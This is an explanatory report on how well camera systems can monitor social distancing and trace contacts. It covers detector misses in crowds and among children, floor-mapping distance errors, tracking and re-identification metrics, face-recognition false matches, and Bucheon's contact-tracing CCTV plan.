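COCO is still a collection of photographs, and most of its classes are irrelevant here. Nae, Moldoveanu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the situation of a building manager with a fixed camera in *IndoorCrowd*. They filmed four busy places on a university campus in Bucharest, trained detectors on two of them and tested them on the other two. The best detector, RT-DETR-L, scored 91.1% at a threshold of 0.5 and 70.4% on the strict average. About 90% of its boxes were correct, and it found 83% of the people. This second figure, its recall, can be lower than its mAP because recall is measured at a single confidence cut-off, while mAP also counts less confident boxes. YOLOv8n, a much smaller detector, ran about 12 times as fast and found just over three-quarters of the people.

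People are harder to detect in crowds. Wang and colleagues tested detectors small enough for cheap hardware on CrowdHuman, where the average picture contains 23 people. Their own design found 71% of the people. YOLO26n, a small detector from the generation before the latest, found 67%, compared with 68% for Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015. Newer detectors need a fraction of the computing power, but at this size they still miss about as many people in a crowd.

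The layout of the scene can matter as much as the software. Nae and colleagues also tried GroundingSAM, a general-purpose model that finds objects a user describes in words. It found 94% of the people in a corridor but only 47% in a crowded atrium, where people looked smaller and furniture hid some of them. SAM3, another such model, found 88% of the people in the atrium, but almost half of its detections were wrong.

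The corridor was the least crowded of the four places, with about five people in view at a time, but it had the highest share of people overlapping someone else in the picture, at 38%. The camera stood at ground level and pointed along the corridor, so people appeared one behind another. A higher camera would probably have separated them better, although it might have made them look smaller.

He, Yu and Wong (2026), in *GateTrace*, measured how many crossings software misses when people hide one another from the camera. Software counting people walking through the tunnels of a football stadium recorded 103 of 129 crossings by people who were clearly visible, but only 40 of 138 by people who were mostly hidden. On a public set of crowd videos, three tracking programs that shared one detector recorded at least 98% of crossings by people in clear view, but 39% to 47% when less than a quarter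 of the person was visible.

Counting a crossing takes both detection and tracking, so either could cause a miss. He and colleagues gave one tracking program boxes drawn by human labellers instead of the detector's. The number of mostly hidden people it counted rose from 99 to 173 of 180. In that system, at least, most of the misses came from the detector's boxes. The labellers' boxes included the hidden parts of people's bodies, which a detector has to guess.

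Some of these losses are easier to prevent than others. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) distinguishes pedestrians hidden by objects from those hidden by other people. An installer can move a camera to see past a pillar, but people in a dense crowd will hide each other from any camera position, except perhaps directly overhead.

Darkness and rain also make detectors miss people. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on pictures taken from cars. On average, they missed 19% of adults by day and 38% at night. Rain raised the average from 18% to 29%. The detectors differed widely. Faster R-CNN missed 4.5% of adults by day and 7.3% at night, while PRNet, which was designed for pedestrians, missed 35% and 73%. Together with Rahim and colleagues' result from the market, this suggests that a suitable detector can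 cope with poor light, but a buyer would want to see a test after dark.

### Finding both people in a pair

Mean average precision scores the detection of each person separately, but a distance monitor has to detect both people in a pair. If a detector finds each person with a probability of 0.85 and its misses are independent, it finds both members of a pair 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and all members of a group of three 61% of the time.

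In practice, misses are not independent. Two people in the same good light are both easy to find, which pushes the true figure above 72%. But people who stand close together tend to hide each other, which can push it far lower.

If 100 people are in a square and 15 of them stand partly hidden behind a companion, the detector might find 95% of the 85 people in clear view and 30% of the 15 who are hidden. It would then find about 85 of the 100, so its recall would still be 85%, but it would find both members of only about 29% of the 15 pairs. Most of the people it missed would be standing close to someone else, and these are the people the system is meant to find.

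The step that deletes duplicate boxes can make this worse. Punn and colleagues set the overlap limit for YOLOv3 at an IoU of 0.7. If one person stands almost directly behind another, their boxes may overlap by more than that, and the software then deletes one as a duplicate. Some newer detectors, including the larger versions of YOLO27, skip this step, but they still have to detect both people.

Yang and colleagues argue that a few missed detections do little harm, because the priority is to establish whether there is any violation. That is reasonable for a live warning in a busy street, where if the software misses one pair, another will probably trigger the same message. Longer contacts are also easier to detect, since two people who talk for ten minutes appear in 15,000 frames and the software needs to detect them together in only some.

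Neither argument helps a contact tracer much, because the tracer needs to find one particular pair, and a person who sits behind a pillar throughout lunch is missing from every frame. The statistics are also biased, because more people hide one another as a place fills up. The software therefore undercounts violations most on crowded days and makes those days look safer than they were.

### Who gets missed

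Detectors miss some groups of people more often than others, and the evidence is strongest for children. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) tested the 24 best-performing detectors from a leading pedestrian benchmark and found that all of them missed children more often than adults.

Li and colleagues found the same with eight later detectors, which on average missed 44% of children and 24% of adults. Faster R-CNN, one of the best, missed 26% of children and 5% of adults. Only 591 of the labelled pedestrians were children, but the gap was statistically significant for all eight detectors. The researchers compared only pedestrians who were reasonably large in the picture and hardly hidden, so these were not especially difficult cases. They suspect that size is the main cause, because children fill fewer pixels.

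A camera in a school corridor would therefore probably miss more close contacts than the same camera in an office. But the study's pictures were taken from cars, so the exact percentages may not apply to a ceiling camera.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier research in which detectors missed pedestrians with darker skin more often. Li and colleagues found almost no difference on average, with detectors missing 30.2% of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7% of dark-skinned ones. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, though by no more than four percentage points. Miss rates for men and women did not differ significantly overall, but at night the detectors missed 37% of women and 33% of men.

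Most such studies rely on labellers who guess people's age, sex or skin tone from a picture. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, avoided this by collecting 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories who had consented and described themselves. Models performed worse on older people, a bias that the researchers say nobody had documented before. Person detection was only one of many tasks in the study, so the finding is a reason to test a distance monitor on older people but does not prove that it will miss them. The dataset includes only adults, so it provides no evidence about children.

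There is less evidence about wheelchair users. Li and colleagues list disability among the characteristics that researchers still need to study. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a suitable collection of more than 17,000 images, with separate labels for people who use wheelchairs, crutches or walking frames, but the images all come from indoor settings such as hospitals.

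LandingAI's rules about the shape of boxes could cause the system to miss people in wheelchairs. Seen from the side, a person in a wheelchair may be nearly as wide as they are tall, so a rule based on people being taller than they are wide could discard a correct box. The detector's mAP would not reflect this error if the developers had calculated it before applying the rule.

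## Turning pixels into metres

After a detector finds two people, the software has to work out how far apart they are in metres. Punn and colleagues set their limit in pixels instead. Most systems calculate the distance from where people's feet touch the floor, while others use how tall people look in the image.

### From the feet to the floor

A pair of formulas links a flat floor to its picture. If a person's feet appear in column u and row v of the picture, their position on the floor, in metres, is

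X = (a·u + b·v + c) ÷ (g·u + h·v + 1)

Y = (d·u + e·v + f) ÷ (g·u + h·v + 1)

The eight numbers from a to h make up the homography, and they stay the same as long as the camera doesn't move. The divisor shrinks towards zero as a point approaches the horizon, so two neighbouring pixels there can represent places many metres apart.

To find the distance between two people, the software takes the column and row of each person's feet from the bottom edge of their box and uses the formulas to convert them into a position on the floor. If the positions are (2.0, 10.0) and (3.2, 10.9), the people are 1.2 metres apart in one direction and 0.9 metres apart in the other, so by Pythagoras's theorem the distance between them is √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5 metres.

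The eight numbers come from floor points that an operator has measured. Each point provides two equations, one for X and one for Y, so four points are enough if no three of them lie on a line. Extra points help because small mistakes in placing them partly cancel out. *Mobile Traffic Camera Calibration from Road Geometry for UAV-Based Traffic Surveillance* (2026), which deals with drone footage, uses more than four where it can, taking them from features such as lane markings and the corners of pedestrian crossings. It then draws a grid of known size back onto the picture to check the result. Formulas that fit the chosen points can still give wrong distances if some of those points were not on the road surface or had inconsistent measurements. A buyer could ask a vendor for the same kind of picture and check the grid against the paving.

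If nobody can measure the site, the scale can be estimated from passers-by. *Limitations of (Procrustes) Alignment in Assessing Multi-Person Human Pose and Shape Estimation* (2024) estimates a camera's height, tilt and focal length from the feet and heads of people walking past. This requires flat ground and upright people, and the scale depends on the height assumed for them.

An operator can also set the mapping by eye. The software draws a circle on the floor around each person, and the operator adjusts two numbers until the circles look right. *Single Image Human Proxemics Estimation for Visual Social Distancing* (Aghaei, Bustreo and colleagues, 2020) tested this with ten operators on three public collections of video. For finding pairs less than 2 metres apart, the software's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 74% in a laboratory, 79% in an open outdoor area and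 77% on the Oxford street.

The researchers compared many combinations of settings with the true distances, and the best ones raised these scores only to 77%, 81% and 81%. Setting the mapping by eye therefore lowered the scores only slightly, and most of the errors had other causes. The scores also leave out everyone the detector missed, so a working system would do worse.

Even a good mapping becomes wrong when somebody knocks the camera. *On-the-Fly Homographies Calibration for Multi-Camera Tracking* (Voihanski, Sinai and Bobrovsky, 2026) describes a remedy for shops where several cameras cover the same floor. The software picks out people whom two or more cameras see at once, compares where each camera's mapping puts them, and adjusts the mappings to bring those positions closer together. It can do this once a day, without storing video.

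This keeps the cameras consistent with one another, but it doesn't check their distances against real measurements. If every mapping makes the floor 10% too large, the distances will be consistent but too long. The method also has to recognise people by their appearance, which a plain distance monitor doesn't need to do.

### How far a few pixels move a person

Suppose a camera hangs 5 metres above the floor and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so that a pixel near the centre of the picture covers about 0.06 degrees. The camera looks down at the feet of someone 10 metres away at an angle of 27 degrees. At 30 metres the angle is less than 10 degrees, and the same pixel covers a much longer strip of floor:

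length of strip = (camera height² + distance²) ÷ (camera height × focal length)

At 10 metres, this is (25 + 100) ÷ 5,000 = 0.025 metres, or 2.5 centimetres. At 30 metres, it is 18.5 centimetres. The values in the table are for a camera pointed at the person's feet.

| Distance from the camera | One pixel too high or low | One pixel too far left or right | Lowest 50 cm of the body hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
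| 10 m | 2.5 cm | 1.1 cm | 1.1 m too far away |
| 20 m | 8.5 cm | 2.1 cm | 2.2 m too far away |
| 30 m | 18.5 cm | 3.0 cm | 3.3 m too far away |

A detector's box is often off by more than a pixel. At 30 metres, a person is just under 60 pixels tall in this camera's picture. If the box stops 6 pixels short of the feet, its IoU with the correct box is still about 0.9, far above the 0.5 that many tests require. But the mapping places the person about 1.1 metres too far away (6 × 18.5 centimetres). If that person is standing 1.5 metres behind a companion, they will appear 2.6 metres behind, and a 2-metre rule will not count the pair as a contact.

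Sideways errors are much smaller, so the camera measures the distance between people who are side by side in its view more accurately than between people in a queue that leads away from it. A camera meant to monitor a queue works better beside it than at one end.

Calibration mistakes also cause larger errors at greater distances. Szulc and Iwanowski (2026), in *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping*, show that the error in a person's distance from the camera grows roughly with the square of that distance. For the camera in the example, a mapping with the horizon 3 pixels out of place would shift the estimated position of someone 30 metres away by about half a metre.

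However, it would move a companion by nearly the same amount in the same direction, so a 2-metre gap between them would change by only about 7 centimetres. A slightly wrong mapping therefore distorts the distance between two people less than a badly placed box, which moves only one of them. Mapping errors matter more when the software has to match positions between cameras.

Szulc and Iwanowski also simulated correcting a faulty mapping with three reference points at known positions. Adjusting the mapping to fit those points reduced the error in 98.8% of cases, by 76.5% on average. Another method, which estimates how the error grows with distance and subtracts it, typically did slightly better but more than doubled the error in the worst 1% of cases. The simulation used perfectly flat ground and a lens without distortion, so correcting the mapping would be harder at a real site.

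### Hidden feet, stairs and slopes

Calibration can't correct for hidden feet. If a bench hides the lowest 50 centimetres of a person's body, the software places the person too far away by the amounts in the last column of the table.

Hidden feet are a common problem in crowds. For *BEV-Net* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), paid annotators marked the feet of 87,746 people in pictures of busy public places. The feet of 27.4% of these people were hidden, so the annotators had to guess where they were.

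Stairs cause the same error even when the feet are in plain view, because the feet are above the floor that the mapping describes. Suppose a person stands on the tenth step of a staircase that rises away from the camera, 20 metres from the camera and 1.7 metres above the floor. The software places them 30 metres away. If a second person stands directly behind the first, on the next step up, the software puts them about 2.1 metres apart. A 2-metre rule would not flag them, although they are almost touching.

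A mapping works on an evenly sloping street if the operator chose the calibration points on the slope, because the street is still geometrically flat. Errors arise when one picture contains several surfaces, such as a pavement, a ramp and a raised platform, because Aghaei and colleagues' method allows only one mapping per scene. An operator could draw a boundary around each surface and calibrate it separately, but would have to do this for every camera.

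### Judging distance from apparent height

Software can also estimate distance from a person's height in the picture instead of from the position of their feet on the floor. A person who looks half as tall as another is about twice as far from the camera, if both are actually the same height. This method can be used on stairs and slopes, and with a moving camera, because it doesn't require the floor's position.

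People are not all the same height, though. Bertoni and colleagues calculate the resulting error for software that assumes everyone has the average height:

error = distance × |1 − mean height ÷ true height|

The software assumes that everyone is 1.715 metres tall, the mean of the European averages for men (1.78 metres) and women (1.65 metres). If two people who are 1.60 and 1.85 metres tall stand side by side, 20 metres from the camera, the software places the shorter one at 21.4 metres and the taller one at 18.5, about 2.9 metres apart. It would place a child of 1.20 metres at the same spot more than 28 metres away. A parent and child holding hands could therefore appear to be well apart.

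Bertoni and colleagues' method uses a neural network that estimates distance from the position of a person's joints in the picture. They tested it on photographs taken from a car in a German city, where its mean error was 0.76 metres, compared with 1.04 metres for a simpler method that assumes fixed body proportions. Both methods detected about 70% of the pedestrians, and the mean errors cover only those detected. The network placed 37% of all pedestrians within half a metre of their true distance and 64% within 2 metres.

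These figures describe each person's distance from the camera. The error in the distance between two people can be larger if the software places one too near and the other too far, or smaller if it misplaces both in the same direction. The network also gives an uncertainty range for each person's distance, and the true distance fell within that range for 84% of people. When the range is wide, a warning system could withhold the alert, and an investigator could leave open whether the pair were in close contact.

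Aghaei and colleagues tried an earlier version of the network on their three sets of video. It scored 73% in the laboratory, 63% in the outdoor area and 55% on the Oxford street, lower than the mappings that people had set by eye. They suspect that the network was fitted too closely to its training pictures. Good results on pictures taken from a car are weak evidence that the network will work with a camera on a lamp post.

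Their own method combines both approaches, using the mapping for the shape of the floor and people's bodies for the scale. It assumes that everyone's torso is 60 centimetres long. On the Oxford street, the method had an F1 score of 81%, compared with 72% when the software used the height of the whole box instead. When someone bends a knee or sits down, the box gets shorter but the torso stays much the same length.

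### A camera on the ceiling

A camera that looks straight down largely avoids these problems. People directly below it rarely hide one another, and each pixel covers only a small patch of floor. It also captures fewer faces. But an ordinary lens covers only part of a large room, so some systems use a fisheye lens to capture the view in every direction, although this distorts the picture.

Lu, Cokbas and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Distances Between People using a Single Overhead Fisheye Camera*, tested one such camera in a 22 by 8.5 metre classroom at Boston University. Their software takes the middle of the box around each person as the middle of their body, then calculates the person's position using a model of the lens and an assumed body height. The researchers compared the resulting distances with laser measurements for 256 pairs of people of varying height.

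When both people were fully visible, the mean error was about 15 inches (37 centimetres). When furniture partly hid both, it was about 56 inches (1.4 metres). When a table hides someone's legs, the middle of the box moves up towards their chest, so the software places them too far from the camera.

The researchers corrected for this by moving the point back down the body. With the best setting for each group, the error fell to 13 inches for pairs in full view and 19 inches for pairs in which both people were partly hidden. Over all 256 pairs, separate settings for visible and hidden people gave a mean error of 14 inches. However, the researchers chose the settings using the same pairs they tested them on, so the error would probably be larger in another room. The software would also need a way to tell who is partly hidden.

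The abstract reports "over 95% accuracy" in detecting people less than 6 feet apart. Only one of the two methods, a neural network, reached this, scoring 95.9% on an easier set of 73 pairs. Those pairs combined pictures of a single person of known height standing in different places. On the 256 pairs of varying height, each method was right 94.5% of the time, with 14 errors.

Only 45 of the 256 pairs were closer than 6 feet, so software that always reported "no violation" would have been right 82% of the time. Lu and colleagues' methods did much better, but all 14 errors could have been missed violations, in which case they found only 31 of the 45 close pairs. The reported F1 score of 79.7% is slightly below the lowest score possible with 14 errors and 45 close pairs, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different count. A buyer should ask how many close pairs a test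 included and how many the system found.

### Crowds and several cameras

When a crowd hides people's feet, their heads are usually still visible. González-Trejo and Mercado-Ravell (2021), in *Monitoring Social-distance in Wide Areas during Pandemics*, use the heads and assume that they are all 1.75 metres above the ground. Differences in height therefore still cause errors, though smaller ones. With a camera 5 metres up, the people of 1.60 and 1.85 metres who stood side by side would appear about 1.5 metres apart. The researchers also used this assumption to prepare the correct answers for their tests, so the tests can't fully reveal the error.

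Dai and colleagues built BEV-Net, a system that detects people's heads and feet. Because a standing person's head is above their feet, the network can use one to help locate the other. It also estimates the camera's height and tilt from the picture, then places each person on a map of the ground. BEV-Net had an error of 1.25 metres, compared with 1.53 metres for Faster R-CNN when both used the same method to estimate the camera's position.

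The 1.25 metres is the average distance from each estimated position to the nearest real person, plus the average distance from each real person to the nearest estimate. A typical position was therefore off by roughly 0.6 metres. But in a dense crowd the nearest person may not be the one whose position was being estimated, so the score can understate the error. Dai and colleagues also tested a simpler method that assumed everyone was 1.75 metres tall. Even with the true positions of the camera and of every head in the picture, its error on the same scale was 3.51 metres.

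Dai and colleagues consider the resulting statistics useful for decisions such as limiting access to a crowded area but "not suited for contact-tracing". An average over thousands of people can be informative even if many individual positions are wrong by half a metre. A contact tracer wants to know whether two particular people were in close contact, and an error of that size may change the answer.

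Extra cameras help because one camera may see a person whom another can't. The master's thesis *Investigation of Social Distancing Monitoring Using Multi-View Detectors* (Janavičius, 2024) tested software that combines several views on a map of the floor before deciding where people are. It used seven-camera recordings of the same outdoor area as Aghaei and colleagues. With the best choice of cameras, the F1 score for detecting distancing violations was 0.805 with one camera, 0.863 with two, 0.905 with three and only slightly higher, 0.920, with six.

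Camera positions could matter more than the number of cameras. One set of four scored 0.829, less than the best set of two, because it left blind spots and included several low cameras whose views people easily blocked. Janavičius trained and tested the software at the same site, so it might do worse at a new one until somebody retrained it there. Each extra camera also needs a mapping consistent with those of the other cameras.

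### Calibration and depth models in 2025 and 2026

Recent software can estimate the properties of a lens from a single ordinary picture, without a measured pattern or floor points. Kocur, Bujňák and colleagues (2026) report in *LiteCalib* that AnyCalib, the best earlier method, estimates the direction of each pixel's line of sight with an average error of about 2 degrees. Their own method is much faster and equally accurate when both are trained on the same pictures.

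An error of 2 degrees is still large for a distance monitor. If the estimated line from the example camera to somebody's feet were 2 degrees too shallow, a person 30 metres away would appear to be 38 metres away, and a 2-metre gap behind them would appear to be about 3.3 metres. Four carefully measured floor points would give better accuracy, so these methods are most useful for old footage or for cameras that nobody can visit.

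To measure distances on the floor, the software needs the camera's tilt and height as well as the details of its lens. *CalibAnyView* (2026) recovers the tilt and field of view, but the height can't be calculated from them. Every distance scales with that height, so if an installer enters 4 metres for a camera that is 5 metres up, the software will make every distance 20% too short.

Depth models estimate the distance in metres to every point in a picture. They don't assume a flat floor or people of average height, so they could in principle handle stairs, ramps and children. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, tested 11 recent models on 4,406 pictures of everyday scenes. They counted a picture as a failure if the model got the distance wrong by more than a factor of 1.25 for at least half of the points they could check. The best model, MoGe-3, failed on 7.7% of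 pictures when it had the correct lens data and on 23.8% when it had to estimate the lens data itself.

In 79% of all failures, the model got the shape of the scene right and only its overall size wrong. One known length can correct such an error, which suits a fixed camera because an installer can measure the distance between two pillars once. But the size error may change with what is in view. 10 of the 11 models estimated scale more accurately in pictures of tables with objects on them than in pictures of the same tables without objects. A correction worked out in an empty hall may therefore be wrong when the hall fills up, so the software should check it against the pillars regularly.

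A picture that passes this test may still be too inaccurate for a 2-metre rule, since a model could pass while placing somebody at 24 metres instead of 20. Even after the researchers corrected the scale of each picture, most models were wrong by about 5% to 7% on average, which is at least a metre at 20 metres. Two people standing close together may share some of that error, so the distance between them could be more accurate, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure this.

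*Pumpire* (2026) comes closer to the test a distance monitor needs. It marks two points in a picture, calculates the distance between them from a model's output and compares the result with a physical measurement. A vendor could run the same kind of test with two people and a tape measure. Some new tools lack such a test. *FIDAC* (Rastogi, Han and Bailenson, 2026) offers free software that estimates the distance between people from their faces in video, but leaves testing its accuracy at different depths and angles to future work.

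## Following people between cameras and naming them

Even an accurate distance measurement describes only one moment, and contact tracing also depends on how long two people stayed close, where they went and who they are. If the software loses track of a man halfway through a conversation, it gets the duration wrong. If it confuses him with someone else as he leaves the building, a health department may quarantine the wrong person.

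### Keeping track of people on one camera

Most tracking software predicts where each person will appear next, then matches a detector's new boxes to those predictions. In the survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, Adžemović (2025) credits a program called SORT with starting this approach. SORT predicts from each person's recent position and speed, then chooses the set of pairings between boxes and predictions that fits best overall.

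Suppose a woman is at column 400 of the picture and moving right by 6 pixels a frame, while a man at column 420 is moving left at the same speed. The software predicts that she will be at column 406 in the next frame and he will be at 414. If the new boxes are at 407 and 413, it gives her ID number to the first and his to the second. But if the two stop to greet each other behind a third person and then turn back, the predictions will match their ID numbers to the wrong people.

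When somebody disappears behind a pillar, the software keeps their number for a limited time and continues to predict their position. If the limit is two seconds, a man who stands behind the pillar for five seconds gets a new number when he comes out. A longer limit could let him keep his number, but it also makes the software more likely to give that number to somebody else who steps out from behind the same pillar.

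Later programs added other clues. Deep SORT also compares people's appearance, and ByteTrack uses low-confidence boxes that other programs discard, which helps it follow people who are partly hidden.

Appearance is least reliable when people overlap, because a box around one person then contains part of another. *FC-Track* (Ju, Zhao and Namiki, 2026) stops updating its record of what a person looks like when another box covers more than 30% of that person's box. After a heavier overlap, it compares the new box with the saved appearance of both people and corrects the match if the other person fits clearly better. Without such a check, a wrong match can persist long after the two have separated.

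### When one long contact becomes two short ones

A patient and a colleague talk for 20 minutes in a lobby. After 12 minutes a delivery worker walks between them and the camera, and the software gives the colleague a new number, so it records two contacts, one of 12 minutes and one of 8. If the health department counts only contacts of at least 15 minutes, the colleague is not on its list, even though the software found both people in almost every frame and measured the distance correctly.

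The software could also swap two people's numbers. If the delivery worker leaves with the colleague's number, an investigator who follows that number to the exit will identify the delivery worker, who was near the patient for a second or two. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) also distinguishes missed associations, which break a person's track into pieces, from incorrect ones, which merge or switch people's tracks.

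Either mistake barely lowers MOTA, an older tracking score. MOTA is 1 minus the total number of missed people, false boxes and identity switches divided by the number of times a person actually appears in a frame. At 25 frames a second, the two people in the lobby appear 60,000 times in 20 minutes. If the new number is the only error, MOTA is above 99.99%.

IDF1 is more useful to a contact tracer. It pairs each real person with a single number, choosing the pairs that fit best over the whole video, and then counts how often people carry the number paired with them:

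IDF1 = correct ÷ (correct + ½ × missed + ½ × wrong)

In the lobby, the patient keeps one number for all 20 minutes and the colleague keeps the paired number for 12, which makes 32 correct minutes. The colleague's last 8 minutes count both as missed, because the paired number is absent, and as wrong, because a different number replaces it. IDF1 gives missed and wrong minutes half weight each, so the score is 32 ÷ (32 + 4 + 4), or 80%.

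That is close to what recent software achieves on public test videos. Ju and colleagues report an IDF1 of 82.8% on MOT17, a standard collection of pedestrian videos, and 80.9% on MOT20, which shows denser crowds. These scores include errors by the detector, so they don't mean that a fifth of all contacts get split. A vendor may quote the score introduced in *HOTA* (2020), which gives equal weight to detection and identity. The same software scores only about 67% and 66% on it, so the two scores are not comparable.

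Better detection alone won't fix these errors. *HIVE-ECIA* (2026) presents an add-on that leaves a tracker's boxes unchanged and corrects only the identity numbers attached to them. In tests of four trackers on two sets of video, IDF1 rose in all eight comparisons, while MOTA changed by at most 0.21 percentage points, so a buyer who looked only at MOTA would hardly have noticed the improvement.

Records of long contacts are the most likely to be broken. If the software has a 98% chance of keeping the right number on a person through any given minute, it has a 74% chance of doing so for 15 minutes in a row. The chance of doing so for both people in a contact is 55% if the errors are independent. Yet the phone data from England and Wales showed that long exposures cause most infections.

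Because contact tracers work from recordings, their software can use later frames to correct earlier matches. The software, or an investigator watching the recording, can join the 12-minute and 8-minute pieces if the second begins where the first ended and the clothes are the same.

Processing time may become a problem, though. On a single graphics card, Ju and colleagues' software ran at 5.7 frames a second on MOT17 and 0.6 on MOT20. An hour of video at 25 frames a second would take more than four hours to process at the first speed and about 42 hours at the second. Skipping frames would save time, but people would move further between the remaining frames and be harder to match.

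### Recognising a coat on another camera

Once the patient leaves the lobby, position and speed are of little use, because the next camera may be around a corner or in another street. Re-identification software therefore relies mainly on appearance. A neural network converts each picture of a person into a long list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for different people. The software then ranks the people on the other cameras by how similar their lists are to the patient's.

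Much of that similarity comes from clothes, so the method has trouble with school uniforms and hospital scrubs, or with a man who takes off his coat on the train. It also has to start again each morning, because people have probably changed clothes. This is a problem for contact tracing that covers more than one day. Tracers in Busan, for example, looked for contacts from the day before a patient's symptoms began, according to *Epidemiological characteristics of and containment measures for COVID-19 in Busan, Korea*.

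Researchers often report rank-1 accuracy, which is how often the top result is the right person. They also report mean average precision, which here measures how high the correct pictures rank in a search, not how well a detector draws boxes. In many of these tests, the person being sought is always somewhere in the collection. In a city, the patient may never have passed the camera, and the software will still rank a stranger first unless it requires a minimum score for a match.

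South Korean authorities now search for missing people in this way. On the island of Jeju, a system searches video from 19,734 cameras in about 10 seconds for details such as red clothes, a hat or a bag, according to Seoul Shinmun's *빨간 옷 영상 입력하자마자”… CCTV 1만 9000여대 10초 만에 실종자 찾아냈다* (2026). It has supported searches for 286 people and helped to find 29 of them. That 10% share doesn't measure the system's accuracy, because police may have found some of the others by different means, and some may not have been on camera. In the city of Anyang, a route-tracking system helped to locate a missing person with dementia in about 4 hours and 20 minutes, according to Edaily's *안양시의 AI 추적 시스템, 실종 치매노인을 가족 품으로* (2026).

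Finding a missing person is in some ways easier than tracing contacts. The police know whom they are looking for, and a family member can confirm a sighting. The police can also tolerate many wrong results, since one correct sighting may end the search. A contact tracer needs the patient's whole route, and then has to identify people whom nobody has described.

### Ten handovers in a row

Errors in following a person from one camera to the next add up quickly. If each handover is correct 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a route with ten handovers is entirely correct about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The table shows the chance that a whole route is correct.

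| Handovers | Each right 90% of the time | Each right 95% of the time | Each right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

Tracing one contact could realistically take twenty handovers between cameras. Investigators might follow the patient across ten cameras to a café, then follow a stranger from the patient's table across ten more until the stranger uses a bank card or reaches home.

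After a wrong handover between cameras, the software follows the wrong person and adds everyone who stood near that person to the list of contacts. The list may look complete, with no sign of where the mistake happened.

The independence assumption is rough because some patients are easier to follow than others. A patient in a bright yellow raincoat may be easy to follow all day, while one in a black suit in the financial district could be lost at every corner. Investigators can break a long route into shorter ones. If a card payment places the patient at a pharmacy at 14:10, the search can restart there, and an earlier mistake no longer matters. Having a person confirm each match would also help, but it would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

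### Putting a name to a face

Face recognition works much like re-identification but compares faces, which stay the same when people change their clothes. The operator sets how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A strict setting produces fewer wrong matches but misses more correct ones, so an accuracy figure means little unless it gives both error rates at the same setting. Tests on passport-style photographs are a poor guide to performance on street cameras. With the camera from the earlier distance examples, mounted 5 metres up, a face 15 centimetres wide is about 14 pixels wide at 10 metres and 5 pixels at 30. The camera films it from above, and during an epidemic a mask may hide the lower half. A zoom lens would capture more detail but cover less of the street. A buyer should ask for results on masked faces recorded by the cameras the system will use.

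Even a very low error rate can produce many wrong names. Suppose a stranger sat at the patient's table, and investigators search for the stranger's face among photographs of 800,000 residents. If the software wrongly matches the face to one in every 100,000 other people, the search returns about eight wrong names. If it also finds the stranger, only one of about nine names is right. If the stranger was visiting from another city and isn't in the collection, every name is wrong.

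Staff can compare the pictures by eye, but the wrong matches will tend to look like the stranger. Narrowing the search works better. If the same software searched only the 200 people known to have visited the restaurant that day, it would return a wrong match in about one search in 500.

Investigators may also search the city's video for the patient's face. If 10,000 cameras each record 1,000 faces a day, the software makes 10 million comparisons and returns about 100 wrong matches for each day of video. Searching only the times and places the patient mentioned would remove most of the wrong matches, but the search would then depend on the patient's memory again.

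South Korean tracers could often get names without face recognition. Under the KI-Pass system, customers scanned a personal QR code at the door. If someone with COVID-19 had visited, health authorities combined the visit records with the names and phone numbers held by the companies that issued the codes. In *Perceived usefulness of COVID-19 tools for contact tracing among contact tracers*, a 2021 survey of 190 Korean tracers, 83.2% rated these codes useful, compared with 86.3% for card records and 80.5% for phone location and camera footage, which the survey grouped together. Only about a tenth of the country's tracers took part, so small differences between these figures mean little.

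The survey also suggests that video could complement the other records. Often only one member of a group pays by card, so tracers have to ask that person who else was there. Video can show that four people sat at the table, and a QR log can list the names of everyone who entered. A tracer could then call them without searching for anyone's face, though the log would not show who sat where.

### Bucheon's plan

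Bucheon, a city of more than 800,000 people on the edge of Seoul, proposed to automate much of this work. Cha describes the plan from a 110-page document the city submitted to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The system would use face recognition and other software to analyse video from more than 10,820 cameras. It would track an infected person's movements, find anyone they had close contact with, and check whether they had worn a mask. The ministry contributed 1.6 billion won (about $1.36 million) and the city another 500 million won.

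Mayor Jang Deog-cheon argued for the system in late 2020, when Bucheon was bidding for the national funding. "It sometimes takes hours to analyze a single CCTV footage," he wrote on Twitter, and he said software would do it in an instant. Some tracers were working 24-hour shifts. According to the plan, tracing teams also relied heavily on what patients told them, which was not always truthful.

According to the plan, the software could track up to ten people at once in five to ten minutes. A member of staff needed half an hour to an hour to track one person, so ten patients would take five to ten hours by hand. The software would save a lot of time even if staff spent several minutes checking each result. But Cha reports no error rates from the plan. If the software got four routes in ten wrong, the team of about ten people who were to operate it would have a lot of checking to do.

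A city official told Cha that there were no privacy concerns, because the system would place a mosaic over the face of anyone who was not a subject. The mosaic would limit what staff saw, but the software would still analyze bystanders, since it has to examine the people around a patient to decide which of them are contacts. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada noted that it was unclear whether the system would use a national or regional collection of photographs to identify patients and their contacts. Without one, face recognition could follow a contact from camera to camera but could not name them.

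Face recognition required patients' consent. If they refused, the official said, the system could still track them by their silhouette and clothes. Tracking without face recognition would probably be less accurate.

Human rights advocates and some lawmakers feared the government would keep the data and use it well beyond the pandemic. Park Dae-chul, an opposition lawmaker who gave the plan to Reuters, called the idea "neo-totalitarian" and objected to using taxpayers' money to monitor the public without consent. The city and the national disease control agency said the infectious disease law permitted the system. The ministry said it had no plans at that time to extend the system nationwide and that the aim was to digitise some of the tracers' manual work.

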